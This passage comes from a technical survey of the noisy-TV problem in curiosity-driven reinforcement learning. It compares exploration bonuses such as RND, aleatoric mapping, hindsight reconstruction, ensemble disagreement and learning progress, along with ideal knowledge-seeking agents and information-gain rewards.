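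If RND's predictor matched the target perfectly on every possible input, the agent would earn no bonus for fresh noise or for a new room. Burda and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to RND and answer it with the digit experiment, where ordinary training did not generalize that far. RND works as a novelty bonus because its predictor does badly on unfamiliar observations, and fresh noise keeps earning a bonus for the same reason.

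The number of random values in each observation matters, as well as whether they repeat. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* includes a test with a car in a valley, where each observation is two numbers, the car's position and velocity. An extra action froze the car and replaced both numbers with random ones between −1 and 1. These pairs never repeat exactly, but after 10,000 draws a new pair is typically only about 0.01 from an earlier one, so the predictor has many similar examples.

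The noise reduced the share of possible car states that the RND agent visited from 45.5% to 28.0%. For an agent with a prediction-error bonus on inverse dynamics features, the share fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. This fits the idea that RND's bonus for simple noise can fade, but the comparison is rough because each method had only five runs and RND explored much less even without the noise. Freezing the car also takes up time, even for an agent that gets no bonus from the random numbers.

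There is less direct evidence about how RND responds to a small set of channels. The ball that changed to one of six colours would be a good test. Raileanu and Rocktäschel included RND in their comparison, but they discuss the ball's effect only on ICM and visit counts.

### A noisy room without a button

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested an agent in a four-room, 11 by 11 maze with even simpler noise, a single random number between 0 and 11 that changed at every step in the bottom-left room. The agent started in the top left and had to reach the bottom right.

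The RND agent got its bonus plus a reward for reaching the goal. The other agent, SGCRL, had no separate bonus. It moved towards observations that its network represented as similar to the goal, and this similarity fell along paths that failed to reach the goal. Without noise, SGCRL reached the goal in 98% of attempts and RND in 90%. The noise lowered SGCRL's success rate by about 8% and RND's by about 11%.

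The agents differed more in where they spent their time. The RND agent stayed in the noisy room roughly two to four times as long as SGCRL did, and it still favoured the room after it had found the goal. It also visited 91% of the possible cells, compared with 36% for SGCRL. Each value of the random number counts as a separate cell, which adds 250 cells to the 121 on the floor. An agent can visit the extra cells just by standing in the noisy room, so a high percentage is a sign of distraction.

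But some of this may be RND's ordinary behaviour. An agent heading for a goal has less reason to enter any side room, and the paper doesn't compare how long the RND agent spends in that room with and without the noise. In another test, the researchers replaced the noise with an irrelevant third dimension that the agent could move through freely. RND again covered more of the space, 65% against 40%, even though there was nothing random to attract it.

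The test also doesn't show what either agent would do with a remote control. An agent with a reason to go elsewhere left the random number behind, but a button that worked everywhere would be available all the way to the goal. SGCRL might be drawn to the button too, because observations that its network has not yet learned to rule out start off looking similar to the goal, and a button can keep producing new ones. SGCRL might still learn to ignore them, since what it learns about one failed path carries over to similar observations. A direct test would give both agents a button that redraws the number in any room and count the presses.

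## Bonuses that discount what cannot be learned

A bonus for unfamiliar observations can keep rewarding an agent for pressing a button whose pictures never repeat. Four other methods are designed to reward only what the agent can still learn, so pressing the button should stop earning a bonus even if every picture is new. Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise from the prediction error. Jarrett and colleagues base the bonus on how well a model can explain a picture after seeing it. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* trains several models and rewards differences between their predictions, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* rewards improvement in a single model.

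We can try each method on the earlier television with 200 random pixels, where the squared error never falls below 0.25 per pixel, or 50 for the whole picture.

### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues call their method aleatoric mapping agents (AMA). Their network predicts two numbers for each pixel $j$ of the next observation. One is the pixel's value, $\hat{s}_j$, and the other is a variance, $\hat{\sigma}_j^2$, which estimates how large the squared error will be. The bonus is

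$$r = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(s_j - \hat{s}_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}_j^2\right]$$

where $D$ is the number of pixels and $\eta$ is a weight that the designer picks. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the network already guesses 0.5 for every pixel but still predicts a variance of only 0.05. A press then earns 0.20. Once the predicted variance reaches 0.25, a press earns nothing.

The network learns the variance from its own errors. For a pixel with squared error $e$, training minimizes

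$$\frac{e}{2\hat{\sigma}^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat{\sigma}^2$$

The first term penalizes errors that are large compared with the predicted variance, and the second stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. If the average squared error is $\bar{e}$, the minimum is at $\hat{\sigma}^2 = \bar{e}/\lambda$. After many presses, the average bonus per pixel is therefore

$$\bar{e}\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\lambda}\right)$$

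This is zero only if $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are equal. In *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, which would make the bonus on our television −0.25 and give the agent a reason to avoid the button. In MiniGrid they used $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, but replaced negative bonuses with zero. A large $\lambda$ brings the trap back. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 2$, for example, 80% of the error would remain in the bonus. This fits their finding that raising $\lambda$ made the agent do worse in *Mario* with the noisy action.

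The network learns the size of its errors whatever their cause, so its variance estimate doesn't distinguish chance from inexperience. A new corridor earns a bonus only if the network hasn't yet learned to expect errors there. If the corridor looks enough like the television, the network may predict a variance of 0.25 when the actual error is 0.04. With $\eta = 1$, the bonus is then −0.21, which discourages the agent from going further. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory. They suggest that randomness in the policy compensated for this, as did removing negative bonuses in MiniGrid.

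The same property helps with the earlier lamp, whose rule the model can't learn. The variance estimate would rise to match the error, so the agent would stop flipping the switches. But it would also stop if a better model could have learned the rule with a little more training.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues used action-triggered noise in all their main tests on agents. In the MiniGrid rooms with the noisy "done" action, the AMA agent visited almost as many states as it did without the noise. The researchers ran five seeds, but they had chosen the learning rate and reward scale based on combined results from the six-room maze with and without that noise. In *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, again with five seeds, AMA scored much higher than ICM, RND and pixel prediction error when an extra action brought up photographs. It also withstood an action that brought up random pixels. Without the extra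 action, ICM and RND did better than AMA, probably because this version of AMA predicts raw pixels.

### Explaining the picture in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues introduce their method with a bet on a hidden die. We bet on 6 and lose. We could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards we can deduce that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which fully explains the loss. Someone who already knows the rules of the game learns nothing more about them from another bet.

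In this method, a network called the generator receives the observation $x$, the action $a$ and the outcome $x'$, and produces a summary $z$. A second network, the reconstructor $f$, receives $x$, $a$ and $z$ and tries to reproduce the outcome. If a button shows one of 16 random channels, $z$ can be the number of the channel shown. The reconstructor can then learn to reproduce the picture exactly, although nobody could have predicted it before the press.

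The generator could cheat by copying the whole outcome into $z$. Reconstruction would then be perfect even in rooms whose workings the agent doesn't understand, and it would have no reason to explore them. The bonus therefore has a second term, which is high on average when $z$ gives away information about the observation and action that came before:

$$r = c\,\|x' - f(x,a,z)\|^2 + \log\frac{p(z\mid x,a)}{p(z)}$$

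Here $p(z)$ is how common this summary is overall, $p(z \mid x,a)$ is how common it is after this observation and action, and $c$ is a weight. A third network, the critic, estimates the second term by learning to distinguish a transition's own summary from those of other transitions. Training the generator and reconstructor lowers the bonus, and training the policy raises it.

Keeping $z$ independent of the action is harder than it sounds. Suppose the generator outputs the channel number after a press and 0 after a wait. Then $z$ reveals which action the agent took. If the agent presses on 10% of steps, it earns $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, from the second term for each press and about 0.15 bits for each wait. The agent would then benefit from pressing more often until it pressed half the time, when both actions would earn one bit. To remove this reward, the generator has to output a random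 channel number even when the agent waits, and the reconstructor has to ignore it. The generator can do this because it also receives random numbers as input.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that if $c$ is large enough, the bonus is never smaller than the KL divergence between the world and the agent's model, which is the part of the average surprisal that learning can remove. They also prove that the bonus reaches zero for everything the agent does, provided the networks can represent the true solution and training finds it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reconstruction term fell to very small values but not to zero, so $z$ probably missed some of the randomness.

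To check for the opposite problem, they added a strip of random grey patches to the bottom of the screen, whose distribution depended on the last action. A network given only $z$ reproduced both the game and the strip poorly. Given $z$ and the action, it reproduced the strip very well but not the game, which is what we would want if $z$ held only the random part. They still found signs of some leakage in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where even a little can matter because knowing the room number reveals most of the picture.

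In *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Kim and Kim (2024) also reward the error in reconstructing an outcome that the network has already seen. But their decoder gets the summary and the action without the previous observation, so the summary has to describe the room as well as any noise. Their bonus is therefore closer to RND's, since it should be high for observations unlike those the network has learned to reproduce. They also add noise when computing the summary, and expect agents to be more robust to a noisy television when this added noise fluctuates quickly.

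### Four kinds of noise in one maze

The most direct test of the hindsight method is the small maze introduced earlier, built with the Pycolab game engine. The agent starts in the top right, and four movable blocks stand on the way to the lower right, where two coins appear in random places. A tracker behind each block records whether the agent got past it. Jarrett and colleagues trained each agent on its bonus alone, with three seeds per method. BYOL-Hindsight is BYOL-Explore with the hindsight bonus in place of prediction error.

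| Noise | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None until the coins | Reached all four trackers | Reached all four, but later stopped exploring | Reached all four |
| Blocks move back and forth at random | Rarely got past the first two | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels over a quarter of frames, whatever the agent does | Did worse than with moving blocks | Did worse than with moving blocks | Explored as well as before, after a slightly longer start |
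| Random pixels whenever the agent does nothing | Chose to do nothing endlessly | Suffered greatly | Explored as well as without noise |

The moving blocks create noise that the agent can choose to watch but can't switch on. Even this noise kept BYOL-Explore watching, while RND could learn the limited number of views the blocks produce.

RND's later decline in the maze without noise has a different cause. Once every view was familiar, the bonus vanished everywhere and the agent had no reason to do anything. A low tracker count therefore doesn't always mean that noise trapped the agent.

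Only BYOL-Hindsight explored the whole maze under every kind of noise. BYOL-Explore, which uses the same features and learning algorithm, failed completely. This is strong evidence that hindsight can overcome the problem of a button that works everywhere, at least in a small maze. The experiment doesn't show whether hindsight is better than the other three methods in this section, since Jarrett and colleagues did not run them in the maze.

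### Disagreement among several models

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* replaces the single predictor with an ensemble of five. Each model starts with different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\|f_i(x,a) - \bar{f}(x,a)\|^2$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average of the five predictions. The next observation does not appear in the formula, so the picture that comes up has no effect on the bonus for that press.

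On the television with random pixels, all five models should learn to predict 0.5 for every pixel. If each model simply averaged the pictures in its own sample of $T$ presses, the expected disagreement would be about $40/T$, or 0.4 after 100 presses and 0.004 after 10,000. The prediction error would still be 50. The argument also applies to events that aren't truly random. The paper's example is a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose exact movements follow the laws of physics but are extremely hard to predict. Models that can't learn the movements may still settle on the same average.

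Neural networks don't average their experience exactly. Suppose each new picture moves a model's guess 1% of the way towards that picture, and the models train on different presses of the remote. The guesses then keep fluctuating around 0.5, and the disagreement between models levels off at about 0.2. That small disagreement could still attract an agent once the bonuses for everything else have faded. A lower learning rate would reduce the disagreement.

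Ensemble members also often converge on the same outputs prematurely, according to Jarrett and colleagues. If every wall so far has been grey, all five models may predict a grey wall in the next room. If that wall is red, all five are wrong, but the agent gets no bonus because they agreed.

The 2019 paper tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors instead of the variance of their predictions, and this did much worse in ordinary Atari games. Two models can make very different predictions that are equally far from the truth, in which case their errors have no variance.

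In the paper's first noisy test, a handwritten-digit task, the disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both the predictable and the random transitions, while the prediction error stayed high for the random ones. EDT favoured the random transitions in a later version of this task.

The Unity maze in which the ensemble beat prediction error contained the remote-controlled television, and the paper credits the maze to Burda and colleagues. But agents in this version could start anywhere, not only in the room farthest from the goal. That probably made the task easier, so we can't directly compare learning speeds between the two papers. The ensemble paper doesn't report how often agents changed the channel either.

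It also tested Atari games with sticky actions, using an unusually high 50% chance of repeating the previous action. Each switch of action could then add as much as one bit of uncertainty. The ensemble did better than agents rewarded for prediction error, although it started more slowly in *Pong*.

*URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train without task rewards, describes ensemble disagreement as "not being susceptible to the noisy TV problem". Its explanation applies once the agent has explored the noise thoroughly, so the bonus may still be higher for noise early on. A small simulation by Mavor-Parker and colleagues fits this. They rewarded an ensemble's disagreement about two sets of numbers, one following a sine wave and one random, and the disagreement decreased over time for both.

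The main practical drawback of an ensemble is the number of models it needs. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports 26.47 million parameters for its version of the ensemble, compared with 2.65 million for a single dynamics model.

### Paying for improvement

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls its method Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It takes up Schmidhuber's old idea of rewarding better predictions, with a new way to measure the improvement. One network predicts the next observation, and $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of its mean squared error. A second network, the error model $g$, learns what $\varepsilon$ usually was before the latest update of the first network. The bonus is

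$$r = g(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon(o_{t+1})$$

This is positive when the prediction is better than the old model's usual prediction for the same observation and action. On the television with random pixels, the error soon settles at 0.25 per pixel. The error model learns to predict $\log 0.25$, which matches the actual value, so each press earns zero.

Because of the logarithm, the total bonus from a place depends on the ratio between the first error and the last. Suppose the agent visits a predictable corridor once per update while the error falls from 0.5 to 0.0005. The bonuses add up to $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. If the error on the television falls from 0.5 to its floor of 0.25, the bonuses for pressing the button add up to only about 0.7. A high noise floor therefore limits the total bonus even while the agent is still learning.

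The balance is less exact when some random outcomes are easier to predict than others. Suppose a one-pixel television is black (0) nine times in ten and white (1) otherwise. The best guess is 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.01 for black and 0.81 for white. With a perfect error model, a press gives a bonus of about +0.44 when the pixel is black and −3.96 when it is white. The average is zero, but the agent may need many presses to learn this. If the designer replaced negative bonuses with zero, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues did in MiniGrid, pressing would give an average bonus of about 0.40 forever.

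*Curiosity-Critic* found a related weakness in its version of Schmidhuber's rule. Because the rule measures progress against a single sample, the agent received spurious rewards in cells with random pixels, and the paper concludes that the method can do worse than a random walk. LPM's comparison is steadier because its error model averages over recent errors, but the current error still comes from a single picture.

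Under certain assumptions, including noise with a bell-curve distribution, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves a link between the bonus and information gain (how much new data change the model's beliefs). It argues that this link requires averaging over possible earlier models, since comparing the new model with just one of them can give negative progress even when the agent has learned something. The proof that progress can be negative relies on an earlier model that fits the data better than the updated one. This can happen when training is imperfect, but not if the updated model is the best possible fit, which the paper says it aims for. The algorithm averages over recent errors instead of possible models, so the theorem doesn't directly guarantee how it will behave.

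### The same noisy action for three methods

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested LPM against AMA and an ensemble. On the handwritten digits, LPM's bonus reached zero for both predictable and random transitions after about 150 steps. AMA's bonus took about 400, and until then it differed between the two. The paper concludes that an AMA agent would temporarily favour the noise, which supports the concern that a variance estimate can be wrong early in training.

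In the earlier test with the car in a valley, the agent triggered the noise itself, by setting an extra number above zero. These are the average shares of possible car states that each agent visited, over five seeds:

| Method | Without noise | With noisy action | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 | 33.1% |
| AMA | 33.0% ± 12.3 | 13.2% ± 4.6 | 60.0% |

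The ensemble was clearly affected, despite its reputation for being immune to noisy televisions. But the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from a bonus for noise and how much from time lost while the car was frozen. An agent that picks the extra number at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, loses half its steps to freezing.

LPM had the smallest drop partly because, without noise, it explored less than the ensemble. With noise, its lead was six percentage points. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of this difference is about seven points, so five seeds are too few to tell which method was better. AMA's low coverage with noise is harder to attribute to chance, but it also did badly without noise, which may mean that its settings didn't suit the task.

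LPM did better in the three-room maze, which was run with ten seeds and both kinds of noise. It visited 1,434 of the 2,176 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the idle action that brought up photographs. Its average over all three conditions was 1,347.6, which implies about 1,269 without noise. LPM therefore explored slightly more with noise than without it, and nothing suggests that the photographs trapped it.

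The paper also states that all the other methods did significantly worse with noise, but this is hard to reconcile with its averages. The second-best method visited 95.3 fewer places than LPM on average, so its own average was about 1,252. No method visited more than 1,276 places without noise, so the second-best method must have averaged at least 1,240 in the two noisy conditions, a drop of less than 3%. The claim could still be right if "second-best" refers to a different method in each condition.

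In three Atari games, the do-nothing action again brought up random photographs. LPM's score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The paper reports larger losses for the other methods. These agents also received the game's own reward, which gave them a reason to keep playing instead of looking at photographs. The scores show that LPM can cope with a noisy action during a task, but the games are a weaker test of its curiosity bonus than the maze, where the agent had no other reward.

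### Noise without a button in 2026

Two papers from 2026 tested curiosity in noisy environments, but both tied the noise to a place. In *Curiosity-Critic*, the agent finds random pixels by moving to the right half of the grid. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* puts a noisy region into a 256 by 256 grid. Its method, C-TeC, bases the bonus on features that reflect how observations relate in time.

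*Curiosity-Critic* found that the noise ruined several older bonuses, while *Temporal Representations for Exploration* found no sign that it made C-TeC explore less. The difference may come partly from what they measured. *Curiosity-Critic* measured how well the agent's model learned the predictable cells, which requires many visits to them. The C-TeC test counted how many cells the agent reached, which was eventually all of them. An agent could reach every cell and still spend most of its time in the noisy region.

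Neither result shows how the agent would respond to a remote control. C-TeC's agent had to cross the noisy region to cover the grid, and it could leave the noise behind by walking on. A button that worked everywhere would let it produce new noise in any cell, so a test would have to compare the number of cells it reached with how often it pressed the button.

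## What an ideal explorer would do

Many of the failures so far could come from imperfect learning. A network may be too limited to model the world, or an agent may never find the better room. Theorists can remove these faults by assuming an agent that predicts as well as its evidence allows and plans perfectly. Such an agent can still choose the television if its reward is surprise, because even a perfect model leaves a bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome, and perfect planning helps the agent collect it.

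### Agents that seek knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an ideal agent that has no task and gets reward only for learning how its world works. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, each of which gives a probability to every observation after every action. Each world $\nu$ has a weight $w_\nu$, which is how strongly the agent believes that $\nu$ is the real world. The agent's forecast, $\xi$, is the weighted average of the worlds' predictions. After each observation, the agent raises the weights of the worlds that gave it a higher probability than $\xi$ did, and lowers the weights of those that gave it a lower one.

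In the most ambitious version, the list contains every world a computer program could simulate, and worlds with shorter programs start with more weight. No computer can run this agent exactly.

Orseau proposed an earlier agent in 2011 that works only when every world on the list is deterministic. He told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* that it may treat noise as information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this type of agent entropy-seeking, because it maximizes its expected surprisal, and calls the 2013 type information-seeking.

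*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the two objectives coincide when every possible world is deterministic. In a deterministic world, an observation can surprise the agent only if the agent doesn't yet know which world it is in.

An ideal agent would therefore lose interest in a simulated television that picks its channels with a deterministic number generator. Suppose the agent knows how the generator works but not its starting number, which is 32 bits long. With 16 channels, each press reveals at most 4 bits, so the agent needs at least eight presses to work out the starting number. After that it can predict every channel, so even a reward for surprise falls to zero.

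### Subtracting the noise that each world predicts

The 2013 agent, KL-KSA, gets its reward for information gain, which is the fall in the entropy of its beliefs about which world is real. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with a software demo of such agents, derives the gain that the agent expects from its next observation:

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi) = H(\xi) - \sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu)$$

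The right-hand side is a standard way of rewriting the sum. It takes the average surprisal under the agent's forecast and subtracts the entropy under each world. The ideal agent can do this subtraction because every world on its list specifies how much noise to expect.

Suppose a button either shows one of two channels at random or always shows channel 1, and the agent considers these two possibilities equally likely. It expects channel 1 with probability 0.75, so its average surprisal is 0.81 bits. Each press has 1 bit of entropy if the button is random and zero if it is stuck, so the expected noise is 0.5 bits. The information gain is the difference, 0.31 bits.

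If the button is random, channel 2 will soon appear and show that it is. After that, the surprise reward is 1 bit per press, more than at the start, and the information gain is zero.

The expected total information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the starting beliefs, which is 1 bit here, but the total surprise reward has no such limit.

The demo in *AIXIjs* shows the difference in a grid world where one tile produces random observations. It compares KL-KSA with two agents that are rewarded for surprise. The Shannon agent's reward is the surprisal, and the Square agent's reward is minus the probability of what happened. Both surprise agents stop exploring to watch the tile, while KL-KSA ignores it.

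Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. The result about traps matters because an agent rewarded only for predicting well could make its own world dull. In the interview, Orseau gives the example of a trap in which every observation is the same whatever the agent does. An agent in the trap would predict perfectly, but a knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to entering it.

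### An alarm and a display

The preprint *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) tests several ideal reward maximizers in one small environment. It contains an alarm that rings either once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine into one of two modes.

In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display stays off. In play mode, it doesn't report this, but its display stays on and shows a digit and a colour. The digit depends on which button the agent presses, and a coin flip determines the colour. In both modes, every other observation after startup reports whether the alarm is ringing at that moment.

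The agent knows the rule for the display in advance, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing. The display is like a television with a remote control, except that the agent can't stop watching. Once it has chosen play mode, random colours appear whichever button it presses, and it can't go back for the report.

For rewards that depend on beliefs, Viteri and colleagues assign probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first alarm report, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on.

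### When one policy's evidence dominates another's

Viteri and colleagues need a way to say, independently of the rewards they are testing, that inspecting teaches the agent more. They ask whether one agent's record of what it did and saw could substitute for another's.

Imagine a clerk who receives the record of an inspecting agent. The clerk doesn't know which world it came from, but may flip coins and wait for a longer record. The clerk must write a fake record for a playing agent, so that fake records have the same probabilities as real ones in every possible world. The clerk can do this by copying the alarm reports, flipping a coin for each colour and filling in the digits for the buttons that the playing agent would have pressed.

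The reverse is impossible. Suppose the clerk has a playing agent's record with 1,000 silent alarm reports and has to add the answer that inspection would have given. The record is the same whether the alarm never rings or first rings at report 1,001. If the clerk writes "it will ring" with probability $g$, the answer is wrong with probability $g$ if the alarm never rings and $1-g$ if it does, so the probability of error is at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. Another silent report would rule out an alarm at report 1,001 but not a later one.

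Viteri and colleagues therefore say that inspecting strictly dominates playing. If a policy inspects with probability $s$, the clerk's smallest possible error in the worst world is $(1-s)/2$, no matter how long the record is.

This standard is strict because it depends on the worst world instead of the average one. After ten silent reports, a playing agent assigns a probability of only about 0.1% to a future alarm, so on average, skipping inspection mainly delays the agent's learning. But the agent can never be sure that no alarm will come. *AIXIjs* gives a similar example, in which seeing any number of green emeralds can't rule out that they will all turn blue after next Tuesday.

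### Surprise and information step by step

The table gives the average reward in bits at each step, calculated from the formulas of Viteri and colleagues. The averages cover all possible worlds, including those where the alarm has already rung.

| Step | Surprisal, inspecting | Surprisal, playing | Information, inspecting | Information, playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
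| First alarm report | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second alarm report | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Third display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third alarm report | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Total so far | 2.88 | 6.59 | 1.88 | 1.59 |

At startup, each mode shows one of four equally likely combinations of digit and colour, so the surprisal is 2 bits in both. In inspection mode, one of those bits is the answer about the alarm. In play mode, both bits are coin flips, but an agent rewarded for surprise gets the same reward in either mode.

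After startup, playing always yields at least as much surprisal as inspecting, because each colour adds 1 bit and the alarm reports are more surprising to an agent that skipped the answer. Over an unlimited run, an inspecting agent collects an expected total of 3 bits, while a playing agent collects 1 bit every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the colours alone contribute about 50 bits.

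A shorter planning horizon doesn't help. Even an agent that heavily discounts the future prefers to play, because the two modes tie at startup. Viteri and colleagues prove that this holds at every discount factor between 0 and 1, for both the Shannon and the Square reward, and for every optimal policy. They credit Orseau and colleagues with showing earlier that surprise rewards attract agents to noise. The new result measures how much evidence an agent loses to that attraction in this environment.

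If the reward is information gain, the agent gets nothing for seeing the colours. An agent that inspects has more total reward after every step than one that plays with the TV, although the second gradually catches up by learning from the alarm reports. An optimal agent therefore inspects at every discount factor and every finite horizon.

### Counts and empowerment

The count bonus in the paper uses the pseudo-counts of Bellemare and colleagues with a very simple predictor. The agent receives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an observation that has already appeared $N$ times. Only four observations are possible, so none stays new for long, but the agent gets a higher total bonus if it spreads its observations over several of them.

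After inspection, almost everything the agent sees is the same blank observation. At most two observations in the whole run are different, the startup answer and the alarm. Viteri and colleagues' bounds imply that over 10,000 steps an inspecting agent collects at most 202, while an agent that plays and always presses the same button collects at least 278. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, all optimal policies skip inspection.

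Earlier, a shrinking count bonus protected the agent because it could leave the television for a less familiar corridor. Here there is no corridor, and the agent has to choose one mode for the whole run. A fading bonus can still make the agent prefer one mode if it fades more slowly there. The preference disappears only if we compare total bonuses over an infinite run, which are infinite for every policy, or average bonuses per step, which fall to zero.

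Empowerment, which rewards influence over what happens next, fails for nearly the opposite reason. It gives no reward for the random colour, but the agent's choice of button determines the digit, which gives 1 bit of influence whenever the display is on. An agent that inspects loses that influence because its display is off and it can't affect the alarm.

In the long run, an agent that always plays averages half a bit of empowerment per step, and an agent that inspects gets none. Optimal policies again skip inspection, whether they maximise this average or a discounted total with any discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the digit is worth about 50 bits to an agent that looks one action ahead, as much as the colour is worth to the surprise agent. An agent can therefore keep playing with a perfectly predictable toy if it can operate the toy.

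Viteri and colleagues find related problems with other rewards in separate small examples. The maximum occupancy principle rewards randomness in both the agent's actions and the states that follow. In their example, one action reveals an unknown bit and the other leads to one of two places at random. Always reading the bit yields a reward of 0 bits, while always taking the random action yields 1. The best policy under this reward reads the bit only a third of the time and yields about 1.58. With another reward, for spreading time evenly over states, every optimal policy picks an uninformative random state and stays there.

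### Why the history alone is not enough

Information gain avoids these mistakes because the agent has a list of possible worlds. The list also matters, for example, when the agent chooses between two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit about the world and the other flips a coin. Whichever button the agent presses first, every later observation repeats the result of that press.

Suppose a reward depends only on the agent's history, and the system that computes it has no information about which button reveals the unknown bit and which flips a coin. The bit and the coin flip are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so for a fixed way of pressing the buttons, the histories have the same probabilities on average under either wiring. The reward therefore can't favour the informative button. If the best plan presses the left button, it earns the same reward on average when that button flips the coin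 as when it reveals the bit.

Viteri and colleagues use this argument against an ideal version of compression progress, Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding an agent for finding shorter descriptions of what it has seen. Their result applies to a compressor with fixed background knowledge. The score may change if the compressor also receives the list of possible worlds, but they do not settle that case.

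### The order in which evidence arrives

The 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues gives two other ways to reward an agent for changing its beliefs, both based on how far its probabilities move at each step. The Absolute reward adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. Neither rewards the agent for seeing random colours whose odds it knows, and both lead it to inspect in the alarm environment.

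They fail in an example with no noise at all. The world contains four unknown bits, so there are 16 equally likely possibilities. One startup action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and makes it impossible to learn the fourth. These are the total rewards without discounting:

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one per step |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
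| Brier (squared changes) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

When the agent learns one of the four bits, half of the remaining possibilities drop to zero and the other half double in probability. The sizes of these changes add up to 1 for each bit, so learning the four bits one at a time scores 4. When the agent learns all four at once, one possibility rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 fall from 1/16 to zero, which adds up to 1.875. A single update can never score more than 2, so learning a lot at once scores less than learning a little several times.

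Both movement rewards make the agent choose the three bits, and they still do with any discount factor of 0.9 or more. Without discounting, information gain does not have this problem, because its expected total depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the start and at the end. The same is true of the Brier reward, with a different measure of uncertainty.

This is consistent with the proof that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. As Viteri and colleagues point out, that proof covers what could still happen from the agent's current position. An agent that chose the three bits can predict everything that may follow, because no remaining action reveals the fourth. Their comparison also counts opportunities the agent has already given up.

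### When information gain rewards every improvement

Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly dominating policy always has a higher total undiscounted information gain than the policy it dominates. The proof assumes that the sets of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite, and that every world starts with a probability above zero. The Brier reward has the same guarantee.

The proof depends on using the average error to bound the worst-case error. If there are eight equally likely worlds and the clerk's average error is 1%, the error in any one of them is at most 8%. So a policy that loses almost no information on average can't lose much in any particular world.

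This link does not hold here because the alarm has infinitely many possible delays. Every policy, whether or not it inspects, eventually gains 2 bits, the full entropy of the starting beliefs, so the total information gained over an infinite run gives no reason to inspect. As the run continues, the only remaining difference between the two modes lies in later and later alarms, which are less and less probable. If the alarm had to ring within ten reports or not at all, an agent that played instead of inspecting would know the answer after the tenth report, so skipping inspection would only delay the answer.

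In a finite version, the agent could still permanently lose evidence by playing. Suppose a single unknown bit, which only inspection reveals, replaces the alarm. A surprise reward still favours the display, but inspecting gains 1 bit of information in total and playing gains none.

Some infinite lists also work. The main extra requirement is that if a sequence of worlds on the list looks more and more like some limiting world, the list must include that world too. The alarm environment fails this requirement. As the delay grows, its worlds look more and more like one where inspection shows that an alarm will ring but it never does, and that world can't be on the list because it is impossible.

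Discounting can break the guarantee even with a finite list. Suppose one startup action reveals one unknown bit immediately, and another reveals two bits, including that one, ten steps later. The second action dominates because the comparison allows extra time. But with a discount factor of 0.9, two bits after ten steps count as about 0.70 bits now, so the agent takes the single bit and never learns the other.

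Sometimes no policy lets an agent learn everything. If the first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other inaccessible, the agent will miss one of them whatever reward it is given.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement, even when the list of worlds is infinite. The score directly measures how well an agent's record can stand in for the records of other policies. However, they prove that no general algorithm can calculate it to any desired accuracy, so it is more a reference point than a usable bonus.

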